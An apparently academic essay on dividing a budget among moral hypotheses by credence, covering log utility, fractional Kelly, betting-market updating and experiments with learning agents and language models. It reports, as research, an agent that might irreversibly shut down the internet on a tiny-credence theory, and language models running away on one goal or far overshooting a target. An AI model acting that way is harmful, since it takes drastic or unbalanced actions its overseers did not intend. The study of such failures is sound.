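Under log utility, an agent has to give something to every hypothesis on its list, because a hypothesis that receives nothing contributes minus infinity to expected utility, which is as bad as losing the whole budget. Even a very small share avoids most of this penalty. If a hypothesis has 1% credence, giving it 0.01% of the budget instead of 1% is as bad as losing 3.6% of the budget, and giving it a trillionth is as bad as losing 20%.

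No real cause is likely to behave like that. One fix is to add a floor of one unit inside the logarithm, making utility $\ln(1+x)$, as if each aim already had one unit from somewhere else. The amounts in the running example change only slightly, to 60.8, 29.9 and 9.3. But the first unit for an aim now has a finite value, equal to the credence in its hypothesis, while the last unit spent on each of the three aims is worth about 0.0097. A fourth hypothesis therefore gets money only if its credence is above roughly 1%. This cut-off depends on the size of the floor relative to the budget, and would be about 0.01% with a budget of 10,000 units.

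The floor makes the allocation depend again on how hypotheses are split. Suppose one hypothesis has 60% credence and the other 40% is divided equally among a hundred hypotheses with separate aims, at 0.4% each. The agent now gives all 100 units to the first. If a single hypothesis held the whole 40%, that hypothesis would get 39.8 units. The difference arises because the floor treats each hypothesis as already having one unit, so the hundred small ones count as already having a hundred units between them. This is reasonable if each of those aims already has some funding, but a mistake if the agent added the floor only to avoid infinities.

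Without a floor, a thousand hypotheses with a credence of one in a million apiece together receive only a tenth of a per cent of the budget. They can receive far more if the agent also weights them by their stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is confident that the best use of money is to save children from malaria, but who has a minute credence in a religion on which another charity saves souls from eternal damnation. If the donor averages linear utilities, a credence of one in a million redirects the whole donation when a dollar does more than a million times as much good on the religious view. In their marketplace model, the religion's representative owns one dollar in every million, whatever the stakes. They count this as a merit of the model, but grant that philosophers still disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake. Log utility gives an agent the same protection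 only if the agent does not increase the religion's weight to reflect its stakes.

### Hypotheses that are missing

A hypothesis the agent hasn't thought of gets none of the budget, and the agent sees no infinite penalty, because the sum covers only the hypotheses on its list. If it had never considered animals, it would divide its budget 86/14 between poverty and art and calculate a loss of zero.

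In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong discusses this danger for machines that learn what to pursue. He argues that people usually expect a machine's candidate goals to be too simple and to leave out something crucial. If the learning process penalizes complexity, even implicitly, the right goal will get a lower probability than unsuitable ones. In the extreme case, it isn't among the candidates at all. Armstrong thinks this is probably the most important problem to solve in the area.

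A common form of the penalty halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, the right one and a crude substitute, and the right one needs ten more bits. The proportional rule then gives the right hypothesis 1/1,025 of the budget, or about 0.1 units out of 100. Nearly all the money goes to the wrong aim even though the agent has followed the rule correctly.

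Diminishing returns can't correct a bad prior. Armstrong first suggests raising the probability of the right goal somehow, and the second-best option is to force the machine to treat its candidate goals more evenly. An agent could also reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of". Since that entry has no goal to fund, the agent would naturally save its share or spend it on looking for better hypotheses.

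### Distrusting one's own credences

Gamblers who doubt their own probabilities often use fractional Kelly, and the algebra behind it shows what the equivalent would be for a budget. If the market's odds imply a probability $m$ and the gambler believes $p$, the Kelly stake is $(p-m)/(1-m)$. Betting a fraction $\lambda$ of that gives

$$\lambda\,\frac{p-m}{1-m} = \frac{p'-m}{1-m}, \qquad p' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)m.$$

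Betting half the Kelly stake is the same as betting the full stake after averaging one's own probability with the market's. In an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, half Kelly means staking 10% instead of 20%, which is the full Kelly stake for someone who puts the chance at 55%. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) offers this as a better justification for fractional Kelly than the usual appeals to caution. Its formula sets $\lambda$ by comparing the gambler's evidence with the market's. A gambler who has in effect seen 20 independent trials, and thinks the market price reflects 60, should use $\lambda = 20/80$, or a quarter. *Never Go Full Kelly* gives a similar rule of thumb, with half Kelly for someone whose information is as good as the market's but different.

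For a budget, the rule mixes the agent's credences with a reference distribution $r$, giving shares $\lambda p_i + (1-\lambda) r_i$. Going halfway to equal shares in the running example gives about 47, 32 and 22 units. If the original credences were right, this is equivalent to losing 5.6% of the budget. Every aim gets at least half the share its credence alone would give it, and at least half its reference share.

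The gambler doesn't have to choose a reference, because the market supplies one. At fair odds, holding cash leaves the gambler with the same money as betting in the market's proportions, whichever horse wins. By contrast, an agent that leaves half its budget unspent does less good under every hypothesis.

Equal shares are the obvious substitute, but they depend on how the agent lists the values. If the agent splits poverty into health and income, each equal share becomes a quarter, and setting the budget half-way between credences and equal shares gives the pair 55 units instead of 47. Adding seven far-fetched hypotheses with negligible credence to the original list would be worse, because together they would get about 35% of the budget. Proportional shares lose their main advantage if the reference gives money to anything the agent can name.

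Other people's credences make a better reference, because dividing a view more finely doesn't change its total number of supporters. If informed people on average put 40% on poverty, 50% on animals and 10% on art, moving half-way towards that average gives the agent 50, 40 and 10. There is good evidence for deferring to averages in forecasting. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online contest in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But those forecasts could be checked against results, and people who are often wrong lose money in a market. Average moral opinion has never been tested that way, so the agent has less reason to trust it, although it still guards against errors peculiar to one agent.

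#### Whether to shrink twice

An agent that has already taken other people's views into account shouldn't average them in again. Demski made this point in a comment on *Never Go Full Kelly*, noting that betting on the average of one's own probability and the market's is full Kelly on one's final probability.

The post also draws on work by Baker and McHale, which recommends betting less than Kelly whenever the estimate of $p$ is noisy. Overbetting reduces growth more than underbetting does, so errors in the two directions don't cancel. For example, a gambler might face an even-money bet with a true 60% chance of winning, and be equally likely to estimate that chance at 50% or 70%. Under full Kelly, the gambler stakes either nothing or 40%, and average growth is slightly negative. Half Kelly reduces the 40% stake to 20%, and the money grows by about 1% per bet on average. Morse, in *Fractional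 Kelly*, recomputed one of Baker and McHale's cases, with a true chance of 70%. The best fraction of the Kelly stake was about a half when the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.2, and close to one when it was 0.05.

Demski couldn't see why this should matter to someone who reasons well about probability. A gambler who knew that the estimates of 50% and 70% were both noise around 60% would believe 60% and bet the full stake. That seems right, so the case for shrinking applies only to agents that can't fully correct their own errors. Few agents can fully correct them, particularly about values, where they have no record of past results to learn from.

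It also matters whether the agent mixes in the reference only at the start or after every update. Suppose its credences are 60/30/10, with poverty at 60%, and it then finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if poverty is what matters than if either rival is. Its credence in poverty rises to 99.3%. If it had averaged its starting credences with equal shares before updating, poverty would get 98.9% of the budget. If it averages with equal shares after updating, poverty gets only 66%, and could never get more than two-thirds however strong the evidence became. Averaging at the start guards against a bad prior, while averaging after every update also guards against errors in how the agent updates.

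Beygelzimer and colleagues propose that gamblers learn $\lambda$ by treating themselves and the market as two experts and shifting weight towards whichever has predicted better. A gambler who does this, starting with equal weights, can never lose more than half of their wealth. An agent dividing a budget among values has no results to score, so it must set $\lambda$ by judgement.

#### Doubt about facts

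Szabo and Modgil propose that a machine adjust its moral credences to its circumstances. Their firefighting robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast of how many lives the insulin will save is unreliable. They therefore cut its credence in utilitarianism to a tenth when it evaluates saving the insulin, but not when it evaluates saving the patient.

Changing credences one action at a time can make an agent choose an action over one that every theory prefers. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories. The first theory scores two actions 10 and 8, and the second scores them 2 and 1, so both prefer the first action. If the agent cuts its credence in the first theory to a tenth of its previous value for the first action only, and rescales, the first action averages 2.7 and the second 4.5, so the agent picks the second. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class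 of methods can violate the *weak Pareto principle* in this way. They see the violation as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and don't think it is necessarily a fault.

A simpler approach for a budget is to keep doubt about whether a project will work separate from the credences. Such doubt is a reason to lower the estimate of what the project achieves under every hypothesis that values it, but it isn't evidence that those hypotheses are false. The same credences then apply to all uses of the money, which avoids the reversal.

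### How evidence moves the shares

Proportional shares change when credences change, and Garrabrant's example of three bettors shows that money in a betting market shifts in the same way. The three bet at even odds on a coin. The first two have \$100 each, and one thinks heads has a 60% chance while the other thinks it has a 10% chance. The third, Marge, has \$200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she puts heads at 35%.

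Each bets in proportion to their probabilities. On net, the first bets \$20 on heads, the second bets \$80 on tails, and Marge bets \$60 on tails, the same as the other two combined. The coin lands heads, leaving them with \$120, \$20 and \$140.

The first two bettors started with equal money and now hold it in the ratio 6 to 1. Heads was six times as likely on the first bettor's view as on the second's, so Bayes' rule also moves Marge's odds between their views from even to 6 to 1. Her probability of heads rises to 37/70, or about 53%, and on the next toss she makes a net bet of \$8 on heads. The first two bet \$24 on heads and \$16 on tails, which is also a net bet of \$8 on heads.

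Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the general result. If bettor $i$ holds a fraction $w_i$ of the money and gave probability $p_i$ to what happened, then after they bet with each other the fraction becomes

$$\frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j},$$

which is Bayes' rule with money in place of credence. In their simulation, 100 bettors with fixed opinions bet on an event that happened in 10 of 15 trials. The money ended up spread over the opinions just as Bayes' rule would have spread credence, with most of it near two-thirds.

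They also prove a limit on the loss from a poor start. Over any sequence of events, the market's total logarithmic score falls short of the best bettor's by at most $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is that bettor's starting share. For the hypothesis that began at 1 in 1,025, the limit would be about 6.9 nats in all. If the best bettor starts with no money, it never gets any, and there is no limit on the shortfall. Bayes' rule likewise can't raise a credence of zero, so an agent that thinks of a new hypothesis has to take credence from the others by some further rule, such as cutting them all by the same proportion. Adding a hypothesis at 5% would then turn credences of 60%, 30% and 10% into 57%, 28.5% and 9.5%.

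Updating in this way requires a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis. A hypothesis about a coin includes a probability of heads, but the hypothesis that art matters most includes nothing comparable. The relevant evidence is more likely to be an argument, or a consequence of the hypothesis that is hard to accept. An agent can still apply Bayes' rule if it can estimate how likely it was to encounter that evidence under each hypothesis. For example, if it is twice as likely to find an objection to the art hypothesis convincing when the hypothesis is false as when it is true, being convinced moves its credences to about 63/32/5. These estimates are rough, and an agent could easily bias them towards the answer it wants.

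*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) uses the link between money and credence to judge forecasters before anyone knows the result. In one example, Bob and Alice update their forecasts of a basketball game each quarter. They score the same on the usual accuracy measures, but Bob twice moves to a probability that Alice had already reached. If they start with equal money and bet against each other throughout, Bob ends up with 41% of it and Alice with 59%, whoever wins the game.

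The method looks promising for values because it doesn't need a final result, which may never come. But Alice gains because Bob comes to agree with her forecasts. Used on moral advisers, the method would reward those who anticipate how opinion will change. That is some evidence of insight only if opinion tends to improve rather than merely drift.

### What it is worth to find out

By Kelly's theorem, learning for certain which hypothesis is right is worth the entropy of the agent's credences, if utility is logarithmic. In the running example that is

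$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) describes this entropy as a gambler's cost of not knowing which horse will win.

Since $e^{0.90}$ is about 2.45, finding out which value matters is worth as much as a budget 2.45 times as large. The benefit depends on the answer, because poverty's funding rises from 60 to 100 if poverty is what matters, while art's funding rises tenfold if art is.

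The result doesn't depend heavily on log utility. The most the agent should pay for the answer is 40% of its budget if utility is linear, 54% at $\gamma = 0.5$, 59% under log utility and 63% at $\gamma = 2$. The linear figure is lowest because an agent with linear utility would put everything into poverty without the answer, and would have a 60% chance of being right.

Real inquiry gives less certain answers. Under log utility, learning only whether poverty is what matters would be worth 49% of the budget if the answer were certain, but 17% if the inquiry gave the right answer only 80% of the time. That is still a large sum, so an agent with a big budget has reason to study the question before dividing the money.

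The prospect of learning more may also be a reason to wait. If the agent has a 10% chance of learning the answer within a year, waiting is worthwhile under log utility as long as the delay reduces what the money could achieve by less than 8.6%. In a comment on *When Goodharting is optimal*, Rohin Shah points out that Armstrong's analysis leaves out this kind of learning. Shah argues that if a machine can still gather information about the right goal, optimizing its current best guess is almost always worse.

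In Lloyd's theory, the representatives decide whether to pay for information. He imagines an infallible oracle that can name the true theory, and an agent with equal credence in two theories. Each theory has a favourite project worth 10 per unit, and both value a compromise project at 9 per unit. Without the oracle, the representatives would agree to put all 100 units into the compromise, which scores 900. With it, the agent would put everything into the true theory's favourite and score 1,000. Both representatives would therefore accept any price below 100, the same limit that averaging gives. The oracle would be worth much more if the compromise were worse.

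Lloyd gets this agreement by assuming that each representative is certain its own theory is true and so expects the oracle to name it, though at most one of them can be right. Under the same assumption, with linear utilities and no compromise available, the representatives in the running example would all accept a price of up to 40 units. Poverty's representative would reject a higher price because it already controls 60 units.

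### When credences change between budgets

An agent that gets a new budget every year may have different credences each time. Suppose it spent 60, 30 and 10 units in the first year, and then swapped its credences for poverty and animals, so that its three credences are now 30%, 60% and 10%.

The simplest policy is to divide the second 100 units 30/60/10. But if utility under each hypothesis is logarithmic in total spending over both years, the agent should treat its own past spending like another funder's. The best totals for 200 units are 60, 120 and 20. Poverty already has its 60, so the second year's money goes 0/90/10. This makes sense when earlier spending still counts, as with paintings the agent has already saved. If each year's needs are new, as with food, the simple policy is better.

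Lloyd also favours current credences, since he doesn't want an agent bound by views it has given up. His rule is that the agent should do what would be appropriate if it had always had its present credences and evidence.

What Lloyd says about evidence is harder to accept. In one case, an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories, 100 units to spend now, and a 20% chance of another 100 later. The first theory would regard an even split of the later money as a disaster. Its representative therefore gives up its whole share of the first budget in return for about 25 of the other side's 50 units if the second budget arrives, which would split the later money 75/25. Lloyd says that if the money does arrive, the agent should instead split it 55/45, as the two sides would have agreed had they known it was coming. He thinks the first theory shouldn't benefit from the agent's earlier ignorance.

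But that deal was insurance. The first theory's representative paid for it in full, and in the more likely case would have got nothing back. If the agent reduces the payout when the insured event happens, the other side gains at the first theory's expense, and a representative who foresaw this wouldn't buy the insurance. Garrabrant's updateless couple instead stick to the plan they made before they knew about the job.

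#### Who keeps the savings

A related objection is that Lloyd's rule penalizes theories that favor saving if it applies to all the money an agent has left, including savings from earlier budgets.

Suppose credences stay at 60/30/10. The poverty and art representatives spend their 60 and 10 units at once, while the animal representative invests its 30, which grow to 60. If the agent then divides those 60 units in proportion to credence, animals get 18, poverty 36 and art 6. The animal representative would have done better to spend its 30 units at the start. Every representative has the same reason to spend early, even when waiting would produce more good on its own view.

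Giving each hypothesis a permanent account avoids this, but the money then stays there even if the agent abandons the hypothesis. If credence in the animal hypothesis later fell to 1%, its account would still hold 60 units. A compromise is to leave the accounts alone while credences stay the same. When they change, the agent multiplies each account by its hypothesis's new credence divided by its old one, then rescales all the accounts to keep the total unchanged. This empties the account of any hypothesis the agent abandons, but otherwise preserves the savings built up under hypotheses that recommend waiting.

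This is also how the money would move if the accounts bet with each other on the new evidence, as Garrabrant's bettors do. Awkwardly, when the accounts' shares of the savings don't match the credences, an account can shrink even though its credence hasn't changed. Suppose the accounts for poverty, animals and art hold 20%, 5% and 75% of the savings, and the agent's credences in them move from 60%, 30% and 10% to 60%, 20% and 20%. Poverty's share falls to about 12% because art's large account has in effect won a bet against both of the others.

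These disputes arise only if each hypothesis is treated as owning a share of the money. An agent that divides its budget because of diminishing returns need not keep separate accounts for them. It can invest money for animals whenever it expects that to do more good, and reconsider how to divide all the remaining money whenever its credences change.

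## What trials with learning agents and people show

The arguments for proportional shares are mostly derivations and thought experiments, but some researchers have trained agents to act on credences in rival moral theories, and others have asked people to choose between compromises. A direct test of the proportional rule would vary the credences, provide a divisible budget and measure the shares. Experiments by Ecoffet and Lehman, Smith and colleagues, Pihlakas and Kuriakose, and Moore and colleagues each do part of this.

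### Votes scaled by credence

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) made an early attempt to build moral uncertainty into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, but their agents had credence in two moral theories that scored outcomes differently. Utilitarianism counted all harm to people, while deontology, which judges actions by rules, counted only harm the agent itself caused.

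Such theories may have no common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want a theory's influence to depend only on the agent's credence in it, a principle they call *proportional say*. In their first method, *Nash voting*, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. Every network starts with the same voting budget and votes for or against each action at every step, which uses up some of its budget. The agent multiplies each network's votes by its credence in that network's theory and takes the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, and doesn't use the Nash product.

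If credence scaled each theory's budget instead of its votes, the result would depend on how the agent lists its theories. Suppose a vote costs the square of its size, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Their budgets buy votes of $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ and $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$, so utilitarianism wins. If the agent then splits deontology into two versions, with 20% credence each and the same recommendations as before, each version buys a vote of 0.45, and deontology wins with a total of 0.89. Budget shares at $\gamma = 2$ also use square roots, so they depend on the list in the same way.

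The second method, *variance voting*, removes strategic voting. For each theory, a network estimates how good each action is by that theory's standards, given what the agent will actually do afterwards. The agent divides these estimates by their typical spread, multiplies them by its credence in the theory, and adds up the results across theories.

### Trolley problems on a grid

The agents moved around small grids while a trolley headed towards a group of 1 to 10 people. In the basic task, the agent could stand on a switch to divert the trolley into a single bystander. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always determined the outcome, however many people were on the track, because each network spent its whole budget on its top-ranked action. The number of people began to affect the outcome when each episode contained two trolley problems and the networks had no information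 about how serious the second would be. The networks could then benefit from saving votes when little was at stake.

Under variance voting, the number of people affected the decision even in a single problem. In a simplified version of the task with one choice between two actions, the agent needs about 84% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley away from two people, but only about 37% to divert it away from ten.

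Ecoffet and Lehman also multiplied all of deontology's scores by ten, which leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged. With five people on the track, an agent that averages the theories' scores diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20% under the original scores, but only if it is above 71% under the larger ones. Variance voting gave the same decisions with both sets of scores.

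In a second task, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, let the trolley hit the group, or, as a compromise, divert it into two people.

| Theory | Push the man | Divert into two people | Do nothing ($X$ people hit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | $-X$ |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is a compromise: neither theory ranks it first, but it avoids the worst result for both. Nash voting almost never chose it, except occasionally when the networks had trained without information about which theory they would face, which made tactical voting harder. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as the number of people rose.

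Variance voting did worse in a third task, which added a "doomsday" action that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. This action is never the best on either theory, but adding it changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores much more than deontology's, so dividing by the spread shrinks utilitarianism's preference between the other two actions. In the simplified version with five people, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley rises from about 57% to 89%. The rat study changed Abdullah's choice of grant in a similar way. Nash voting gave the same decisions with and without the extra action.

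Ecoffet and Lehman considered a third way to give theories influence in proportion to their credence, which is to choose among them by a weighted lottery. They object that an agent with 0.1% credence in a theory that forbids all technology might then shut down the internet forever. If the agent draws again at every step, the chance that this happens within 1,000 steps is about 63%. Repeated lotteries over irreversible actions, unlike lotteries over single units of a budget, make it likely that some theory with a tiny credence will eventually determine the outcome.

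#### From votes to shares

These experiments varied the credences but measured which action the agent took, so they didn't test proportional shares. The same voting rules generally wouldn't produce proportional shares either. Suppose an agent has 60% credence that poverty matters and 40% that animals do, with linear utilities. If the networks vote once on how to divide 100 units, poverty gets everything. If they vote on each unit separately, they can concentrate their votes on some units and give up others, which makes this a Colonel Blotto game. In the standard solution, poverty gets about 67 units on average and animals get 33. Variance voting gives all 100 to poverty because it adds up linear scores.

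The experiments are also small. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once and compared the results by plotting which action the agent took at each combination of credence and number of people. Training was sometimes unstable under Nash voting. Because they trained the networks on many different credences, a designer can change an agent's credences later without retraining it.

In later formal work, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) proposes ranking actions by the credence-weighted median of the theories' scores, or by an average that leaves out extreme scores, so that a theory with very low credence can't dominate because it assigns enormous stakes. But the median protects minorities less than the majority. In the running example, poverty has more than half the credence, so the median score of any division is poverty's score, and the median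 rule gives poverty all 100 units.

Szabo and Modgil, who adjust credences to the circumstances, discuss systems that learn people's moral preferences from simulated dilemmas. In their example, a self-driving car is in a tunnel, and people who see only two options may judge that it must crash and risk its passenger to save three pedestrians. If a real tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, injuring people less severely, the sacrifice may no longer seem required. Credences taken from a survey may therefore not apply to a choice with different options.

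### Agents that take logarithms

A second group of experiments tested the logarithm instead of the credences. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, trained agents with two objectives, performance and "alignment", which here means avoiding damage. Their main new agent transforms its estimate $x$ for each objective and adds up the results, using

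$$f(x) = \ln(1+x) \;\; (x > 0), \qquad f(x) = 1 - e^{-x} \;\; (x \le 0).$$

Gains therefore have diminishing returns, while losses get rapidly worse as they grow. The 1 inside the logarithm acts like the floor of one unit in the budget problem. Taking no action has a value of zero, and the exponential lets the agent rank outcomes worse than that.

Smith and colleagues compared this agent with one that adds up the objectives directly and with a threshold agent, which first makes sure alignment is good enough and then maximizes performance. In one task, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and may drop one if it holds two. Dropped bottles break in one version and can be picked up again in another. In the other tasks, the agent has to close doors behind it or avoid pushing a box into a corner. The table gives the average score, which counts damage heavily, over 5,000 rounds of learning,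 repeated 100 times.

| Task | Linear sum | Log–exponential | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| Doors | −0.5 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Box pushing | −15.0 | −10.3 | 10.8 |

The log–exponential agent did much better than the linear one in two tasks, somewhat better in a third and slightly worse in the fourth. The threshold agent did far better than the others at pushing the box. After training, the best of the new agents and the threshold agent scored about the same, so they differed mainly in how many mistakes they made while learning.

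Part of the linear agent's disadvantage came from its weights. When Smith and colleagues cut the performance rewards to a hundredth of their size, the linear agent's score with breakable bottles rose from 1.5 to 6.0, above the log–exponential agent's 5.5. In the box task it rose from −15.0 to 10.8, just below the log–exponential agent's 10.9. A linear sum can therefore do well if the designer finds the right weights.

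The logarithm makes those weights less important for gains. The log–exponential agent's score with breakable bottles stayed between 5.5 and 6.5 as the performance rewards were scaled from a hundredth to a hundred times their original size. For large gains, the agent behaves almost like one with log utility, whose budget shares don't depend on efficiency. The exponential used for losses is still sensitive to scale. When the alignment penalties were a hundred times larger, the log–exponential agent scored −3.5 with breakable bottles, while the linear agent scored 6.1.

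The results also depend on what the agent takes the logarithm of. Smith and colleagues first applied the transformation to the estimated total of future rewards, and then to each reward as it arrived. In the second version, the log–exponential agent lost its advantage over the threshold agent in the breakable bottles task and did much worse in the doors task. Transforming each reward separately makes the result depend on how the rewards are divided. Ten rewards of 1 add up to $10\ln 2 \approx 6.9$, while a single reward of 10 gives only $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$. For the same reason, an agent dividing a budget should apply the logarithm to an aim's total, not to each payment.

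Even the first version differs from log utility, because the agent takes the logarithm of an expected total, as the Nash bargaining rule does. For gains, it therefore has the same tolerance for lotteries that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt criticized. The experiments support using curvature to balance objectives when the right scale is unknown, but they gave the objectives equal weights and no credences, so they don't test whether shares should equal credences.

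### Language models with two goals

Pihlakas has continued this work with a programme for giving AI systems concave utilities. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) distinguish *homeostatic* goals, such as maintaining body temperature, which have a target level that is harmful to exceed, from goals that have no upper limit but for which each further gain should count for less. An agent with only homeostatic goals would stop spending once it had met every target, whereas the proportional rule always spends the whole budget.

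Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on both kinds. In the test closest to the budget problem, the model could divide up to 10 units between two goals at each of 100 steps. After each step it received its totals and a reward with diminishing returns. Each model took each test ten times. Without a hint to keep the goals balanced, both models often ended up giving everything to one goal. The hint helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

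The paper gives examples of individual runs. The equivalent budget loss measures how serious the imbalance was, assuming that the two goals matter equally and utility is the logarithm of each final total.

| Run | What the model did | Final totals | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no hint | All 10 units to the first goal from step 11 | 1,076 and 154 | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini, with hint | All 10 units to the second goal from step 6 | 125 and 1,105 | 40% |
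| Haiku, with hint | Alternated between 5/5 and 6/4 | 659 and 571 | 0.3% |

The worst failures usually came after a good start, and the models seldom recovered. They had similar trouble with homeostatic goals. Both models could mostly keep one quantity near its target, but not two. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding to a quantity that was already too high, made each addition five units larger than the last, and finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

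Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, warn against judging such models by their average behaviour. If a model gives everything to the first goal in half its runs and everything to the second in the other half, its average division is even. A test of proportional shares would have the same problem, because an agent that drew one hypothesis with probability equal to its credence and gave it the whole budget would match the credences on average without ever splitting the budget.

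Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that one explanation may be that developers train language models on linear sums of objectives, and they cite a 2022 Anthropic paper that combined helpfulness and harmlessness this way. They also suggest that the models copy patterns in their own earlier answers, which fits the published runs better. A linear sum that weights two goals equally scores 5/5 the same as 0/10, so it gives the model no reason to move away from 5/5. But GPT-4o mini went from 5/5 to 4/6, 3/7, 2/8, 1/9 and then 0/10, as if it were continuing a number sequence.

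Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are weak evidence about current systems. The test measured whether a model splits at all between two equally important goals. To test the proportional rule, an experimenter could tell the model that it has 60% credence in one goal and 40% in the other, then vary those numbers and check whether the model's shares change to match.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also plan a test with *complementary goods*, such as left and right shoes, where more of one is almost worthless without more of the other. Balance matters even more for these goods than under log utility, but they fit the budget problem less well because the budget's aims are separate.

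### Which compromise people choose

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people in the United States to choose between health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. The proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or lengthen lives. In one example, the proposals would save the groups the following amounts per medical visit.

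| Proposal | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | \$51 | \$1 | \$1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | \$1 | \$101 | \$101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | \$51 | \$51 | \$51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum of benefits, while the third has the highest Nash product. Participants had to say which proposal was "the best compromise". Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw bar charts in which the largest area marked the highest sum, three-dimensional charts in which the largest volume marked the highest product, or both.

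| Charts | Chose the product's favourite | Chose the sum's favourite | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

People clearly favoured the product over the sum in every condition, even when the chart drew attention to the sum. The same pattern appeared in another set of scenarios, which had no charts and used amounts drawn at random between 1 and 101. However, people who saw only numbers may have struggled with the task. When the same proposal was best under both rules, only 42% of them chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

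The choices show that people reject a simple sum, but they don't show that people use log utility. In the example, adding up power utilities selects the third proposal at any curvature above about 0.47, so someone with $\gamma = 0.5$ or $\gamma = 2$ would make the same choice as someone with log utility. Moore and colleagues did rule out some alternatives. Whenever the rules disagreed, participants preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one that was best for the worst-off group, and to the one selected by a sum with an inequality penalty of any size. Moore and colleagues doubt that people multiply the numbers in their heads.

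Language models were given the same problems, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the option with the highest product even more often than people did. But when the rules agreed, in scenarios built from the amounts 1, 51 and 101, it beat guessing only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product. It did better with random amounts. Claude 3 behaved similarly, while smaller models were closer to guessing. GPT-4's choices when the rules disagreed are therefore poor evidence that it was applying the product rule consistently.

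Moore and colleagues also checked how often the choice of rule matters in three existing collections of moral judgments. The sum and the product disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (1.5%) in one, 3 of 291 (1.0%) in another and 89 of 12,600 (0.7%) in the third. They disagreed in about 17% of the randomly generated scenarios. Disagreement should be much more common when the options include every possible split of a budget, as in the running example with linear utilities.

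The study has limited relevance to value hypotheses. The groups were always the same size, so it didn't test whether shares should follow group size, let alone credence. The participants were also choosing between benefits to people, who have interests that a false hypothesis lacks. Asking for a "compromise" may also encourage people to give everyone something.

An experimenter could address both problems by asking participants to divide 100 units among groups of 60, 30 and 10 people that want different projects. Of the three main rules, maximizing the sum would give everything to the largest group's project, maximizing the product would split the budget 60, 30 and 10, and a preference for equality between projects would give each a third. Other participants could divide the same budget among three theories with credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, after learning that only one is right. If participants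 split the money among groups but concentrated it on the most likely theory, their willingness to compromise would depend on having people to compromise with.

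## The case for and against proportional shares as an AI agent's default

A designer could make the proportional rule an AI agent's default, so that the agent divides any budget in proportion to its credences unless it has a specific reason not to. This default makes sense only if the agent should split its budget at all, and the example of Armstrong's robot shows when it should.

### Armstrong's robot

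*When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that moves one square at a time along a row of three. Each turn at the correct end earns a reward of 1, but the robot never finds out which end is correct. With 50.1% credence in the left end, it should go there and stay forever, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points makes the right end irrelevant. This looks like a case of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

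Armstrong argues that the policy is not a mistake. Suppose someone who cares only about the right-hand reward must choose the robot's policy before knowing which reward it will find likelier. Each reward has an even chance of being the likelier one. If the robot follows the likelier reward, it has a 50% chance of spending almost every turn on the right, which averages half a point a turn. If it shuttles between the two ends, it spends half its turns in the middle square and only a quarter on the right. This person would therefore have the robot follow the likelier reward, and so would someone who cares only about the left-hand reward. They would disagree only after learning the credences.

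Moving money between aims loses none of it, so a budget needs a slightly different argument. Suppose three aims receive credences of 60%, 30% and 10%, and nobody knows in advance which aim will get which credence. With linear values, concentrating the budget on the most credible aim and splitting it proportionally are equally good for each aim in expectation, because each policy gives it a third of the budget on average. But if the credences are accurate, the right aim has the 60% credence 60% of the time. Concentrating therefore gives the right aim 60% of the budget on average, while proportional shares give it 46%. Supporters of all three aims who want money only if their aim is the right one would agree in advance to concentrate.

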